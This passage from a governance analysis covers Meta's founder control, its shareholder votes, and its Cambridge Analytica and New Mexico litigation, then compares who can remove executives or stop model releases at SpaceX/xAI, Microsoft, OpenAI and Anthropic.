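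They also did not try to remove Zuckerberg. Without his own votes, he would have kept his board seat with 79%. John Elkann was the only director who would have fallen short of half, at 44.6%, and he had missed enough meetings that Meta had to disclose it. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee responsible for pay and nominations, got 56%.

Investors who know they can't change the result may vote differently from investors who can. A fund can safely support a proposal for equal voting rights that has no chance of passing, and another may not bother to study a child-safety proposal that Zuckerberg will defeat anyway. The adjusted figures are therefore an imperfect guide to how outside shareholders would have voted with real power, and they are probably more reliable for lopsided votes than for close ones.

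### Child-safety proposals from 2021 to 2026

Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argues for the 2026 proposal on behalf of investors who held over $800 million of Meta stock. Proxy Impact, which helps shareholders with such campaigns, estimates that proposals related to child safety won 56% of independent shareholders' votes in 2021, 57% in 2022, 54% in 2023 and 59% in 2024. At Meta's usual turnout, 59% of independent votes is about 18% of all votes, so all of these proposals lost. Proxy Impact does not claim a majority of independent votes for the similar proposal in 2025, so independent support had probably fallen below half.

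Support collapsed in 2026, when outside shareholders cast about 1,358 million votes against the pay report and 169 million for it, or eight to one. This happened even though recent events should have strengthened the argument that child safety was a financial risk. Two months before the vote, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had found against Meta, and its shares fell 8%. A Delaware court had also ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against such claims, and the European Commission had reached preliminary findings that could lead to a fine of up to $12 billion.

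The change in the request explains part of the drop. Earlier proposals asked Meta to publish targets and measurements for child safety, while the 2026 one asked the board's pay committee to study whether to link executives' pay to child safety. Many investors think directors should design pay packages, and the board made that argument in its reply. But shareholders have also become less willing to support social and environmental proposals at US companies since 2021, and the other harm-related shareholder proposals at Meta also did poorly, with 14% to 33% support.

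The 2026 proposal to link pay to safety could not have affected Zuckerberg, who rejected the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters, because he takes a salary of $1 and gets no bonus or stock awards. This was another weakness of the proposal, and its sponsors only partly acknowledged it. The link could have affected the executives below him, whose target bonuses rose from 75% to 200% of salary in 2025. "Progress on societal issues" was one of four official priorities for those bonuses, but Meta gave it no weight, and Proxy Impact found no sign that it influenced the 2025 payments. On the day of the Los Angeles verdict, Meta disclosed stock awards worth up to about $900 million, which executives can collect in full only if the company's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031.

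If outside shareholders had been able to outvote Zuckerberg, they would probably have made Meta publish figures on child safety between 2021 and 2024, but it seems unlikely that they would have brought about the protections themselves. Meta has still not published the figures in the form they wanted. This is a real drawback of founder control, because published targets give journalists, parents and regulators something to check. But the first majority of outside shareholders came in May 2021, more than a year after Zuckerberg decided to keep the filters, and none of the proposals asked for a change to the product. By 2026 the same investors would not even ask for a feasibility study. Three months later, the states obtained default time limits and an outside auditor in the $18 billion settlement.

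### Majority votes at companies without a controller

At Microsoft, shareholders can pass a proposal that the board opposes. They did so in November 2021, when about 78% of the votes favored a report on how well the company's sexual harassment policies worked. The board hired a law firm to review the policies in January 2022 and published the result that November, 12 months after the vote. Apple's shareholders passed two proposals in March 2022. One, for a civil rights audit, received about 54% of the votes. The other, for a report on contract terms that might stop employees from speaking about harassment or discrimination, received a bare majority. Apple hired outside lawyers for both, and by December it had promised not to use such terms to silence staff.

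Directors responded to these votes within a year. But the votes at both companies concerned the treatment of employees, which costs little to improve compared with changing a default setting on a social network. Amazon offers a closer parallel. In 2019 its shareholders voted on two proposals, one to stop selling facial recognition software to governments and one to commission an independent study of its risks. The first got about 2% of the vote and the second about 28%, and Jeff Bezos's stake was far too small to explain either defeat. Amazon stopped selling the software to US police a year later, during nationwide protests over policing.

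The gun maker Sturm Ruger is the best example of a successful shareholder vote on a dangerous product at a company with one vote per share. In 2018, about two-thirds of the votes favored a report on the company's efforts to monitor violence involving its guns and make them safer. After the vote, its chief executive pointed out that the proposal could not force the company to change its business. Ruger published the report in early 2019, as requested, but defended its existing practices and did not change the guns.

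### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Zuckerberg's votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under the SEC's 2020 thresholds, a company may leave out a proposal on much the same subject as a recent one if support in the latest vote was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. These percentages include the controller's votes. Zuckerberg casts about 69% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes needs roughly 16%, 48% and 81% of the outside votes to meet the three thresholds.

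The child-safety pay proposal got 3.4%, below the lowest resubmission threshold, so Meta has grounds to refuse a repeat for the next few years. The equal-votes proposal, which has come up many times, cleared the 25% threshold by 1.5 points with the support of 85% of the other voters. If 80% of them had supported it, Meta could have refused to put it to another vote, although that much support would easily pass a proposal at a company without a controller.

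The SEC has also given companies more freedom to exclude proposals. A company that wanted to leave one out used to ask the agency's staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop responding with their own view to most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. A company could exclude a proposal if it declared that it had reasonable grounds, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to sue. A month earlier the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had questioned whether Delaware law entitles shareholders to put nonbinding proposals to a vote, and the agency had put a rewrite of its shareholder proposal rule on its 2026 agenda. Meta's May 2026 ballot still carried ten shareholder proposals.

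Votes at controlled companies would be easier to interpret if the companies reported results by share class. An earlier shareholder proposal asking Meta to do this got 17.1% of the vote, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. The 2026 version, from the treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund, got 20.1%, or almost two-thirds of the outside votes. Meta declined, so outsiders still have to estimate the results by class.

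### Cambridge Analytica, from first knowledge to penalty

Lawsuits can challenge decisions that shareholders never vote on, and the longest-running set against Meta stems from a personality quiz app. In 2014 and 2015 Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, paid an academic to collect Facebook data through the app and build personality scores for about 30 million Americans, according to the SEC. The app also collected data from its users' friends, and the total eventually reached about 87 million profiles.

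The date by which Facebook knew about the misuse is unusually well documented. The Guardian reported on the harvesting on 11 December 2015, and the SEC (2019) stated in a court complaint that Facebook knew by that month that the researcher had improperly sold the information. For more than two years afterwards, Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data might happen. It suspended Cambridge Analytica on 16 March 2018, the day before the Guardian published a much larger story based on a former employee's account.

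| Event | Date | Months after December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook suspends Cambridge Analytica | March 2018 | 27 |
| First shareholder files a suit on the company's behalf | April 2018 | 28 |
| Facebook agrees to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion and the SEC $100 million | July 2019 | 43 |
| Directors settle the shareholder suit during the trial | July 2025 | 115 |
| Delaware court approves that settlement | April 2026 | 124 |
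| New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion | October 2026 | 130 |

The choice of action date matters here too. Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, and the change covered existing apps by May 2015, months before the knowledge date. In December 2015 it removed the quiz app and demanded that those holding the data delete it. It did not tell the affected users until April 2018, 28 months later. So Facebook was quick to cut off apps' access but slow to check on the stolen data or warn the affected users, the steps that draw attention to the problem.

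Facebook had been under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, since July 2012. In March 2018, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating whether the company had broken that order. Facebook's board approved a $5 billion payment in June 2019, and the next month the company agreed to a settlement that included the payment and new obligations lasting 20 years. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020.

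### The suit against Meta's directors

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controller, and any money they win goes to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company sues. Shareholders can act in the board's place if they persuade a judge that the directors could not decide fairly, for instance because they would be suing themselves or the person who chose them, and a controlling founder can't vote such a suit down.

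The plaintiffs, led by the California teachers' pension fund, accused Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and several directors of failing to make Facebook obey the 2012 order. This kind of claim, named after the 1996 Delaware case Caremark, succeeds only if directors made no real attempt at oversight or knowingly ignored warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that no Caremark claim had reached trial before this one.

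The plaintiffs also argued that the directors had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being held personally liable, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025). If true, this would be a clear example of a private benefit of control. Zuckerberg held about 13% of the equity, so he would have borne about $130 million of every extra billion that Facebook paid, and the other shareholders would have borne the rest. The defendants denied the claim, and no court decided it.

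The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025), which includes a case history written by lawyers for both sides, shows how much work it took to get that far. Three shareholders first had to win a separate case for access to Facebook's records, which produced 33,888 pages. The judge refused to dismiss the main claims in May 2023, five years after the first complaint. Lawyers questioned 26 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg, and the judge imposed sanctions over emails Sandberg had deleted. Four attempts at mediation failed.

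Dale and Ortutay (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg hoped the Supreme Court would dismiss an $8 billion privacy lawsuit*, report that the trial opened on 16 July 2025 with about $8 billion at stake. The two sides settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg testified. The defendants agreed to a $190 million payment to Meta, less legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing. The payment was under 4% of what Meta had paid the FTC.

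Meta also agreed to change some of its rules. A board committee will get a quarterly summary of all identified privacy issues, employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and Zuckerberg will no longer decide whether a director has a conflict of interest. The quarterly summary matters most for response times because it gives directors a regular source of bad news that does not depend on the founder. But this change came ten years after the Guardian's first story, and it still relies on directors who owe Zuckerberg their seats to act on the information.

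A derivative suit has a clear advantage over a vote in making a controlled company respond, but it is slow and addresses past conduct. It also protects the company's money rather than its users. If Facebook had broken the FTC order and never paid for it, the plaintiffs would have had little loss to claim.

### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

States can sue companies directly over harm to users. New Mexico sued Meta under its Unfair Practices Act, and in September 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that the company had misled residents about privacy and about how it handled misinformation, hate speech and other harmful material. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury counted 43,899,720 willful violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $219.5 billion.

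On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced the penalty to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Vanian (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico Cambridge Analytica case*, quotes his reasons for thinking the maximum was justified, which included "the involvement of senior Facebook leadership" and how long the company repeated its misstatements. Interest runs at 15% a year, or $3.75 billion, until Meta pays. Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal, where so large a penalty from a state of about two million people will get close scrutiny. This case is separate from the child safety case in which another New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March.

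Even reduced, the judgment is five times the FTC penalty and about 130 times the derivative settlement, but the delay weakens it as a deterrent. Discounted at 10% a year, a judgment due in October 2026 would have been equivalent to a cost of about $9 billion in December 2015, roughly half of Facebook's revenue that year. With a one in ten chance of such a judgment, the figure falls to $0.9 billion. A founder who expects to be in charge for decades has more reason than a hired executive to take a distant cost seriously, so founder control should have encouraged caution, though at Facebook it evidently did not encourage enough.

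### Whether directors must weigh harm outside the company

James McRitchie, an investor and longtime campaigner for shareholder rights, sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors in Delaware to try to hold them responsible for harm that doesn't show up in the company's accounts. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies and lose money on the others when Meta damages public health or political stability, so directors who serve those investors should consider these losses.

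Suppose an index fund owns 0.1% of every listed company, and a feature would add $1 billion to Meta's value but take $3 billion off the others. The fund would gain $1 million on Meta and lose $3 million on the rest. Zuckerberg, with 13.5% of Meta and comparatively little in other listed companies, would gain about $135 million. McRitchie argued that the directors were running Meta for a shareholder like Zuckerberg when most of its owners were like the fund.

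In April 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, and so must aim to increase its long-term value, whatever else those shareholders own. Directors may consider harm outside the company when this plausibly serves the company, for instance by avoiding lawsuits or keeping users' trust, but they need not reduce a harm that will never cost the company anything.

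The ruling applies equally to a company without a founder in control. Apple's and Microsoft's directors have the same duty, although Apple is incorporated in California and Microsoft in Washington, so Delaware's courts would not decide their cases. The ruling therefore removes one legal route by which dispersed shareholders might have made a board more careful than a founder. The large index funds could still vote out directors who ignored damage to the rest of their portfolios, but what happened in May 2026 gives little reason to expect that they will. A company that wants a broader duty can become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

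### The fight over Meta's non-voting shares

On 21 October 2026, the day of the New Mexico judgment, Meta announced a plan that would make Zuckerberg's control more durable. Every shareholder would get one new non-voting Class C share for each share they own. Meta would then use Class C shares to pay employees, buy companies and raise money for AI data centers. This would avoid the gradual dilution of his voting majority that comes from issuing new one-vote shares.

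Meta has usually offset that dilution by buying back its own stock, which helped raise Zuckerberg's voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, but when it announced the plan it had made none for four quarters because its cash was going to AI. Zuckerberg also wanted to be able to pay a proposed California wealth tax, on the November ballot, without selling high-vote shares.

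Zuckerberg's majority was in no immediate danger. He has about 3,419 million of Meta's roughly 5,620 million votes and keeps a majority until the total passes 6,838 million, so Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares before he lost it. At roughly $590 each, the price implied by a market value of $1.5 trillion, those shares would raise some $700 billion, which matches the estimate Gerut found in a company filing. Employees' stock awards, at $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026, would take decades to reach that amount.

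With Class C shares, the company could raise the same $700 billion and he would keep about 61% of the votes. His stake in the equity would fall from 13.5% to about 9%, and the wedge between his votes and his equity would grow from 47 points to 52. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning about controllers with small stakes, his private preferences would then carry even more weight in Meta's decisions. He could also sell a fifth of his own Class C shares at once, but for each of the rest he sold, he would have to sell or convert a voting share as well.

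According to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026), two steamfitters' pension funds and two individual investors filed the suit on 27 October. They estimate that Zuckerberg could immediately sell about $23.8 billion of stock. A special committee of three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, had negotiated the terms with him. The plaintiffs contend that the three were not independent, pointing out that Xu is a personal friend of Zuckerberg and had given at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax.

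Zuckerberg opened the negotiations in August by asking for 20 Class C shares per existing share and a pay package. The committee called this "excessive" and discussed resigning if the two sides could not agree. The plaintiffs allege that he "bullied" its members by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California. Meta replies that the whole board approved the plan on the independent committee's recommendation. A 2025 change to Delaware law protects many deals between a company and its controller if a committee of disinterested directors approves them in good faith, so the outcome may depend largely on whether the court finds that the committee's three members met that standard.

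In April 2016 Facebook proposed a class of non-voting shares that would let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his stock and keep control of the company. The first lawsuit came within days, according to Reuters' *Facebook Hit With Lawsuit Over Plan To Issue New Stock* (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that the plan would also have let him keep control during two years in government. The other shareholders did not have the votes to block the plan, but the litigation led Facebook to withdraw it in September 2017, shortly before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify.

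The new plan's opponents have had some early success in court. In early November the court scheduled a January hearing on whether to block the plan temporarily, and rejected Meta's request for a full trial before the shares were due to start trading on 19 January 2027 (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Meta then agreed to hold off issuing the shares. The court has combined ten lawsuits into one, and the trial is due in April 2027 (Scott 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*).

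In a similar dispute, the same court blocked a restructuring of Cloudflare's stock that would have preserved the founders' control, and it has allowed the company to seek an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

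## Who can overrule whom at the frontier AI developers

Some of the leading AI developers belong to companies whose founders hold voting control. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin can decide shareholder votes if they agree, and Meta's AI unit answers to Mark Zuckerberg. SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI makes the Grok models, also has a controlling founder. Microsoft is conventionally governed. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body with a public mission can choose most or all of the directors.

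At an AI developer, the decision most likely to affect the public is whether to release a new model. For these companies, the sorting test's question about who can block a decision therefore becomes who can stop a release.

### SpaceX and Microsoft

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a share exchange that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. In April, Elon Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June. At its target valuation of $1.75 trillion, that was about 4% of the company, too little to end Musk's voting majority.

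Musk can elect the whole board, so nobody inside SpaceX can remove him or stop a release he wants. Outside pressure may also have weakened, because SpaceX can cover losses at its AI business that a stand-alone xAI would have had to explain to new investors. SpaceX made about $8 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from rockets and satellite internet.

Microsoft develops its own AI models and sells OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also chairs the board, so directors who wanted to dismiss him would have to organize against their chairman. Shareholder proposals would be too slow to affect a release. The review that Microsoft's shareholders voted for in 2021 took 12 months to appear, and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

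### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for its plans, so in 2019 the directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The nonprofit's directors kept full control. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board.

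That November the board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Press reports also described fears that he was commercializing products too quickly, and a quarrel with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic.

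Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of Altman's removal. It pressed privately for his return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the board named Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, replacing Mira Murati, whom it had appointed two days earlier. Microsoft responded that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the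 right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors had every formal power they needed, and no shareholder could vote them out. But OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff, who could quit. Microsoft's offer made quitting much less risky, because employees could move together and keep working with Altman. If 91% of them had left, the board would have controlled a company of about 70 people. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission.

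OpenAI's board might have won if it had been better prepared. The directors published no details of Altman's alleged lack of candor and had no lasting successor ready, so staff had little reason to take their side. Even so, the episode is strong evidence that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive can be ineffective when employees are loyal to him and a rich investor is willing to hire them all. Almost the reverse happened at WeWork, where founder Adam Neumann had to leave despite holding plenty of votes.

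### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and reduce the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where much of its work takes place, had authority over the change. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, though investors still got the profit cap removed.

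OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. It keeps that power as long as it owns one share of a special class, however small its overall stake. In October 2025 it owned 26% of the equity, Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. The foundation can also veto certain major transactions and changes to the company's stated public benefit.

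The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto company actions relating to safety and security, which presumably include releasing a model. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. Under OpenAI's charter, however, directors deciding safety and security issues may consider only the mission, and they cannot be liable to shareholders for doing so.

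Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months. If votes matched equity in October 2025, Microsoft held 36% of those votes (27 of 74 percentage points), so nobody could reach two-thirds without it. Microsoft would lose this veto if OpenAI issued other investors new shares equal to about 7% of the October total, because its share of those votes would fall to a third (27 of 81). Even after a removal, the foundation would choose the replacements.

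The foundation's independence from the company is limited because, at first, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. If they vetoed a release, they would mostly be overruling themselves. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Altman selected the current board, though D'Angelo, who took part in dismissing him, was still a member after the restructuring.

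In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing (Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In July, it added the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards, and it could list in 2027 (Dina (2026), *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the structure made a listing difficult.

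### The argument that mission guardians backfire

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there, call people like the foundation's directors "self-appointed mission guardians". Such guardians can sacrifice profit for a mission over the objections of investors, who cannot easily replace them. Critics usually expect guardians to give way to investors, business partners and staff, and so do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

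The argument is that shareholders can hold a director accountable by judging her on profits and replacing her, but there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity by which to reward a guardian. Guardians are therefore, in Fried and Reiter's phrase, "agents without principals".

This description doesn't fully fit OpenAI's directors, since the attorneys general can apparently intervene if the foundation keeps company directors who act against the mission. But the point about measurement is hard to dispute. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Eldar and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School also write that "beneficial AI" is not a precise operational standard, though they read OpenAI's structure quite differently.

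Fried and Reiter's main evidence is the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11 in which nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission and brand. In July 2021 it announced that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee, because he also sold ice cream in the occupied territories. Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response, and years of lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right to keep selling, against the directors' wishes.

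In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business. The new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

The case is weaker evidence against guardians than it first appears. The arrangement lasted about 21 years without an open break, and the board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the announcement, but that period includes January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business.

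Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI, where the arrangement broke down after almost five years. Two breakdowns in about 26 company-years is a rate of 8% a year, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%, which gives investors very little basis for pricing the risk.

The claim that OpenAI's guardians defeated their own mission depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Altman would have stayed in charge anyway, so the additional damage was the loss of the safety-minded directors and, later, of researchers such as Sutskever and Murati, who left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter say only that the episode may have caused or hastened those departures. Some of these researchers might have left anyway, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years earlier without any boardroom revolt. Fried and Reiter also concede that the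 directors may have had other motives for firing Altman, such as disliking him.

Fried and Reiter call the guardians at both companies "fully insulated" because investors had no formal way to remove them. But OpenAI's directors gave way within five days, and Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's directors within a year. These events support the usual criticism that guardians do too little, since they lost once enough investors and staff turned against them.

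Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will choose to install guardians, and they note that Sutskever and Murati did not do so at their new companies. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help society much, because rivals would take the business those companies gave up. The same objection applies to any company that holds back alone, including one whose founder decides to. It is strongest for dangers that arise no matter who builds the technology, and weaker for harm to a company's own users, because a veto can protect them even if a rival is less careful.

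Eldar and Ørberg see a different danger. They argue that the restructured OpenAI resembles Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, whose controlling foundation spends its income on charitable causes. The OpenAI Foundation has already committed $25 billion to health programs, disease research and AI resilience. A foundation that funds charitable work from company profits shares the investors' interest in those profits. For that reason, Fried and Reiter think Novo Nordisk has no severe conflict between its foundation and its investors, but they think OpenAI still does. If Eldar and Ørberg are right, the foundation is more likely to approve a risky release than to wreck the company by blocking one.

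### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it too gives a separate body power over its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power, over time, to elect a majority of the directors.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of its board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, pointed out in an online forum that Jay Kreps left the board in May, which by Kingston's count reduced the trust's appointees to three of six directors. Outsiders could not be sure which directors the trust had chosen. Kingston thought Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, as a trust appointee.

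Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's current structure, which has five classes of stock. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
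| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, one share | 50.1% of general votes, including for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust can elect and remove most of the directors, who could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a release. The trust has no general vote and no economic interest in the company, and its class of stock does not let it veto a release directly, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Acting through the board would probably be slow if the trustees first had to replace directors who disagreed with them.

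Two outside observers doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. In June the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI systems. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, and one of the five seats is still empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

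### The founders' single share

Anthropic's founders own little of the company. Dario Amodei's stake of about 2% is one of the smallest held by a founder-CEO taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

The numbers in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) give a slightly lower figure. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so the total is roughly 16.9 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4%, and all seven together own about 10%. Their share of the votes exceeds their share of the equity by at least 40 percentage points. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would widen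 the gap to about 48 points, roughly the same as Zuckerberg's at Meta.

The founders can use this power only if a majority of the seven agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the result, as at Alphabet when Page and Brin disagree.

The share also expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which requires five founders to leave. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, that would take about 22 years on average. At 10% it would take about 11. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

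Until then, by his reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This changes the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter praised in May, which they said let a supermajority of investors remove the trust. Fried told Gioino that the threat of removal would stop guardians from going too far. Class A holders now have at most 49.9% of general votes, so they could not form a majority of those votes without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust mainly has to satisfy the founders and staff, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

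Eldar and Ørberg responded to worries about the earlier version by arguing that investors would probably use it only in extreme circumstances, not to direct ordinary business. They pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, when investors had commercial reasons to intervene but left the trust alone. The founders and employees may show the same restraint. But OpenAI's crisis shows that an AI company's staff can decide who runs it even without a vote, and Anthropic's staff have some votes. Employees who fear for their jobs and equity could help the founders remove a trust that blocked a profitable model, though employees worried about safety could refuse to help.

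Anthropic's founders also face pressure that their votes do not protect them from. Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which it will owe whether or not it holds back a model (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down AI development only if the whole industry does.

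### What a refusal would cost each decision-maker

If holding back a model lowered a company's value by $10 billion, Musk would lose about $4.2 billion at SpaceX, the OpenAI Foundation $2.6 billion and Zuckerberg $1.35 billion at Meta. Anthropic's founders would lose about $1 billion between them, and its trustees would lose nothing.

By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, people who bear little of a decision's financial cost are freer to follow their own convictions. Anthropic's trustees should therefore find it easiest to refuse a release, whether for a good reason or a poor one. Musk has the strongest financial reason to go ahead. The foundation's incentive falls between theirs, because its directors don't profit personally but a smaller endowment would leave less money for its charitable work. All of them face the competitive pressure on their company, and this comparison leaves out what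 each would lose in a disaster.

Anthropic's founders control ordinary shareholder votes but not the election of most directors, so the company only partly meets the definition of a founder-controlled firm. OpenAI does not meet it, although Altman's return in 2023 suggests that a chief executive without voting control can be almost as hard to remove as one who has it.

### Formal powers and their known uses

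The table lists the main powers at each developer as of December 2026.

| Developer | Power | Who holds it | Known use | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Remove the chief executive, stop a release, change the structure | Musk, through his votes | None against his wishes | Whether any director has opposed a Grok release |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | The same | Page and Brin together, through their votes | They gave the top job to Sundar Pichai in 2019 | What part they play in release decisions |
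| Meta | The same | Zuckerberg, through his votes | None against his wishes | Whether directors review releases |
| Microsoft | Remove the chief executive or stop a release | The board, which shareholders elect | None since Nadella took over | Whether directors have ever delayed a model |
| OpenAI | Appoint and remove directors | The foundation | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within five days | The terms of a possible listing |
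| OpenAI | Veto actions on safety grounds | The foundation's safety committee | No known veto | Which releases it has questioned |
| OpenAI | Remove up to a third of directors in a year | Two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation | None known | Whether Microsoft can still block a removal |
| OpenAI | Object to changes in control | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Kept the nonprofit in control in 2025 | What would lead them to intervene again |
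| Anthropic | Elect and remove most directors | The trust | Several appointments, including Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan | Whether the trustees have opposed management |
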